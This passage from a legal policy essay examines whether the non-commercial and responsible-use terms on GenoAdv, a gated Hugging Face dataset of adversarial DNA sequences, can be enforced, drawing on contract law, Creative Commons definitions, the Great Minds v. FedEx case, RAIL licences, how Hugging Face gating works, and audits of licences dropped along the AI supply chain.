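In 2024, a California trial judge went further in social media company X's case against Bright Data, a firm that collects public posts. He held that X's terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted. Henderson and Lemley expect much to depend on whether other courts follow him.

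*ProCD* closely resembles the GenoAdv situation because it also involved a non-commercial term on a collection of facts. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which decided *ProCD*, so MAGICS Lab, or more likely its university, would have a favorable precedent if it could sue there. It might not be able to sue a user from New York or Singapore in Illinois, because the terms on the dataset's page do not specify which courts or law would apply.

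Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who accept it, so if a student accepts GenoAdv's terms and gives the files to a friend, the friend isn't bound. Other laws do little to fill this gap. In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the main American statute on computer hacking, which had once seemed to offer a way to punish people who broke a website's terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, the statute no longer covers people who misuse material they were allowed to obtain.

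Companies have shown little interest in testing whether such terms are enforceable. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Meta sent takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

They would therefore prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those. A law binds even people who never accepted any terms, and it is made through a public process, whereas a company writes its terms alone and enforces them when it suits the company. They also warn that terms can discourage honest research without stopping bad actors. For example, they consider a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis arguably harmful to society. GenoAdv's ban on clinical use covers only one dataset,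 but the same concern applies.

MAGICS Lab has a better case than the companies Henderson and Lemley had in mind, because it makes users accept its terms and isn't trying to keep competitors out of a market. Its ban on exploiting deployed systems is also the kind of specific rule, far removed from copying, that they think is most likely to survive in court. They concede that terms can work without a court, too. A company may comply to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win, and psychological research suggests that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. A laboratory can also write terms quickly, without waiting for a statute on adversarial promoters that no legislature is likely to pass.

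This reply is persuasive about honest users but much less so about attackers. The people who obey an unenforceable term are mostly those who worry about breaking rules, and they were never the main danger. A statute can also be useful without mentioning adversarial examples. Someone who submits an altered scan to cheat an insurer commits fraud wherever the scan came from, and prosecutors can act whether or not that person accepted any terms.

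### What "non-commercial" means

MAGICS Lab does not define "non-commercial", so a court would probably look at how other licences use the word. The best-known definition comes from Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free copyright licences. Its *NonCommercial interpretation* defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

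Creative Commons defines non-commercial use by its purpose, not by who the user is. A company may use material under a non-commercial license for a purpose that isn't mainly commercial, and a charity that sells copies may be in breach. The definition includes the word "primarily" because almost every activity has some connection with money. Creative Commons deliberately offers a principle instead of a list of permitted uses, and it believes actual disputes are rare.

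People understand "non-commercial" differently. In a survey that Creative Commons published in 2009, only 43% of creators and 42% of users said the organization's definition was essentially the same as their own, although most of the others considered it compatible.

Creative Commons also says that its licences have no effect on activities that need no copyright permission. If nobody owns GenoAdv's sequences, a Creative Commons non-commercial licence on them would not restrict anyone. Creative Commons adds that a publisher's own explanation of "non-commercial" does not become part of the licence.

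The best-known American case on these licences is the Second Circuit's *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018). Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, sold its mathematics curriculum as books and offered it free under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. School districts paid FedEx shops to copy the material for their classes. Great Minds sued FedEx for copyright infringement, arguing that shops copying for profit need a paid licence.

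FedEx admitted that its copying was commercial and that it could not have relied on the licence in its own right. But the judges treated it as an agent of the schools, whose purpose was plainly non-commercial. They saw no difference between a teacher who uses the school's photocopier and a school that pays a shop to make the copies. They said that if Great Minds wanted to prohibit this, it should have done so in the licence. Authors Alliance (2020), a group that advises authors on copyright, lists a similar ruling by the Ninth Circuit in a case against Office Depot.

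By the same logic, a university could pay a cloud-computing company to store GenoAdv and train models on it. Researchers who want a stricter rule would have to state it clearly in their terms.

### Four people who want GenoAdv

The table shows how GenoAdv's terms would probably apply to four imaginary users, if a court read "non-commercial" as Creative Commons does.

| User | The non-commercial term | The other clauses | Prospects of enforcement |
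|---|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory hardening a research model | Allows it | Allow it, as long as the data stay out of patient care | Good, but seldom needed |
| A diagnostics company testing its own product | Excludes it | Probably exclude it too | Good, because the company has a name and lawyers |
| A state-funded attacker | Allows it | Prohibit an attack on a working system | Almost none |
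| A hobbyist | Allows it | Prohibit testing on somebody else's live system | Poor |

University laboratories are the intended users, but the terms can be hard to apply even to them. If a company pays for part of the research, the funding alone does not settle whether the use is commercial under the Creative Commons definition, because the main purpose might still be a public study. It is also unclear what happens if the laboratory publishes its hardened model and a hospital adopts it. Users promise not to use the dataset in real medical decisions, but the terms do not make clear whether that includes a model trained on it.

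**The diagnostics company** wants to find weaknesses before they hurt a patient, but its purpose is commercial because it is testing a diagnostic product that it intends to sell. Hiring a university to run the test would probably not help. FedEx could rely on the schools' purpose because it was acting for them, and a university acting for the company would presumably share the company's commercial purpose.

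The company could apply to the lab for special permission, but the lab sets no deadline for deciding, and a company preparing a product for a regulator might not be willing to wait.

**A state-funded attacker** has no profit motive, so the non-commercial term does not exclude it, and it could call its preparations research. It would break the terms by trying to exploit a system in use, and perhaps earlier, because users also promise to use the data responsibly. These terms are unlikely to deter an attacker prepared to sabotage a hospital. It can register under a false name, and foreign governments are often immune from lawsuits.

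The hobbyist may download the files and test them on a model at home. Uploading an altered sequence to a company's live ancestry service would break the promise not to exploit deployed systems. The lab would then have a claim but no obvious loss, because the harm fell on the ancestry company. That company is not a party to the contract, so it would have to rely on its own terms of service or on the general law.

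A "non-commercial" term restricts people by whether they seek profit, not whether they intend harm. That may be reasonable for a textbook publisher, whose sales suffer when others sell copies. For attack material, it can exclude a company trying to protect patients and allow a saboteur who isn't seeking profit. GenoAdv's ban on exploiting deployed systems prohibits the sabotage on paper, and the company can use the material if the lab grants it special permission.

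### Licences that restrict behaviour

Some AI developers use licences that let anyone use the material, including for profit, but prohibit particular uses. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. According to Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, these add behavioural restrictions to a traditional open-source licence, such as bans on surveillance or generating misinformation. Open versions, called OpenRAIL, let people share and adapt the material but require them to pass the restrictions on.

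Licences that restrict use are fairly common. The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in 2026 for *License Distribution on Hugging Face*. OpenRAIL, which restricts how a model may be used, was the third most popular licence family, after the standard open-source licences Apache and MIT. Almost 70% of the models had no licence.

A behavioural term would suit attack material better than a non-commercial one. A laboratory could let anyone use its adversarial examples for any purpose, as long as they do not submit them to a system without the operator's permission. The diagnostics company could test its own product without asking. The hobbyist could experiment at home but not on the ancestry service, and the state-funded attacker would be in breach from the first unauthorized attempt. Security testers already work under a similar rule, because an authorized test and a break-in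 may use the same tools.

A badly drafted behavioural term can also exclude defenders. The OpenRAIL licence on the original Stable Diffusion image generator, for instance, prohibits using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. A similar clause on an attack dataset might stop a hospital from using the dataset to check a diagnostic model.

RAIL terms are no easier to enforce against people who never agreed to them. Like other licences, they bind third parties through copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers a trained model's parameters. A RAIL licence on altered DNA would have the same weakness. If someone clicked to accept the licence, however, a ban on attacking other people's systems would probably hold up better than a ban on commercial use in courts that are strict about pre-emption, because attacking systems has so little to do with copying.

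### What the gate on Hugging Face does

A gated dataset on Hugging Face at least makes users see the terms. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, the owner turns on the gate in the dataset's settings. The owner can also add checkboxes and questions, such as the user's company or country, to the standard request for contact details. One of Hugging Face's examples is a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only.

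By default, the site approves every request automatically. The owner can switch to manual review, so that nobody gets the files without the owner's approval. MAGICS Lab does not mention reviewing requests, so GenoAdv probably uses the default setting. Manual review would be a step towards vetted access.

Hugging Face stores the contact information, and the owner can download a list of people who asked for access. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that publishes voice recordings in under-served languages, uses its gates mainly to collect this information. Its *Sharing data on Hugging Face and platform access* explains that it gates some datasets to keep track of who uses them and to be accountable to the people who recorded their voices, and that access is usually automatic.

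According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the owner of a gated dataset can remove a user's access at any time, even if the site granted it automatically. This stops further downloads from the page but doesn't affect files the user already has, and Hugging Face's guidance on gating describes no way to see what people do with those files. The gate gives a laboratory evidence that a user accepted the terms, but not that the user later broke them.

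Hugging Face's own terms may complicate enforcement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a May 2026 clause under which anyone who makes a repository public grants every Hugging Face user a permanent licence to use, copy, distribute and adapt the content through the site's services. GenoAdv's page is public, although its files are gated, so a user accused of breaching the lab's terms might cite this clause. The lab could reply that its own terms are more specific and that the user accepted them separately. The lab's reading seems more natural.

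If someone uploaded a copy of GenoAdv without the gate, the lab could ask Hugging Face to remove it. But the takedown procedure that ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026 is for people who believe that content infringes their intellectual property. To use it, the lab would have to claim a right in the sequences, which it probably doesn't have. Hugging Face can also suspend accounts, so it might still choose to help.

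### How terms get lost

Terms can also disappear without anyone intending harm. A 2025 audit covered 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a more permissive licence. Someone who found such a project would have no reason to suspect that its model came with conditions.

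Jewitt and colleagues checked whether the licence text was included at all. They traced chains in which developers trained a model on a dataset and then built the model into an application. They limited this check to chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a permissive label, such as MIT or Apache. These licences require anyone who redistributes the material to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice.

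| | Number checked | Lacked the full licence text | Had both the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 3.2% |

Only about 35 of the 1,015 datasets included the text of the licence that their label named, whereas 74.2% of GitHub applications had both parts. Notices were seldom passed on, however. Of the models trained on a dataset with complete documents, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of the applications that used a model with complete documents kept the model's notice.

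These figures don't measure how often people break non-commercial terms, because none of the audited chains had such terms. Developers may also be more careless with a licence that permits nearly everything than with a strict one. But if even a short MIT notice is rarely passed on with a dataset, a page of conditions on a website is unlikely to be. MAGICS Lab could make its terms more likely to stay with the data by putting a copy in every GenoAdv folder.

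### Making the same data without the terms

Someone can avoid GenoAdv's terms without breaking them, because the team offers its attack software to everyone under the MIT License. The other inputs are also public. Other researchers had already published the datasets that the original DNA sequences come from, and the attacked models have been released by their developers.

Newly generated sequences might differ from GenoAdv's, but they would serve the same purposes. The person who made them has not agreed to a contract with the lab. Even if copyright covered GenoAdv, it would not help the lab, because it prohibits copying but not independently producing something similar.

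Regeneration would also make breaches harder to prove. If an investigator found an adversarial promoter sequence in a hospital's files, even an exact match with one in GenoAdv wouldn't prove that the attacker had downloaded the dataset, because running the same software on the same input could produce the same sequence. If the sequence didn't match, there would be even less reason to connect it with the dataset, and the lab's list of users would be of little help.

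There is also a legal reason to put the stricter terms on the software instead of the data. People wrote the software, so it is almost certainly copyrighted, whereas the sequences probably are not. A non-commercial or behavioural licence on the software could have bound everyone who copied it, including people who got it from somebody else. The team could put stricter terms on future versions, but anyone who already has the current version could keep using and sharing it under the MIT License.

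Stricter terms on the software would also have limits. Copyright protects the team's code, not the method it implements, so a programmer who had read the published descriptions of the attacks could write a new program that does the same thing, and the team's licence would not apply to it.
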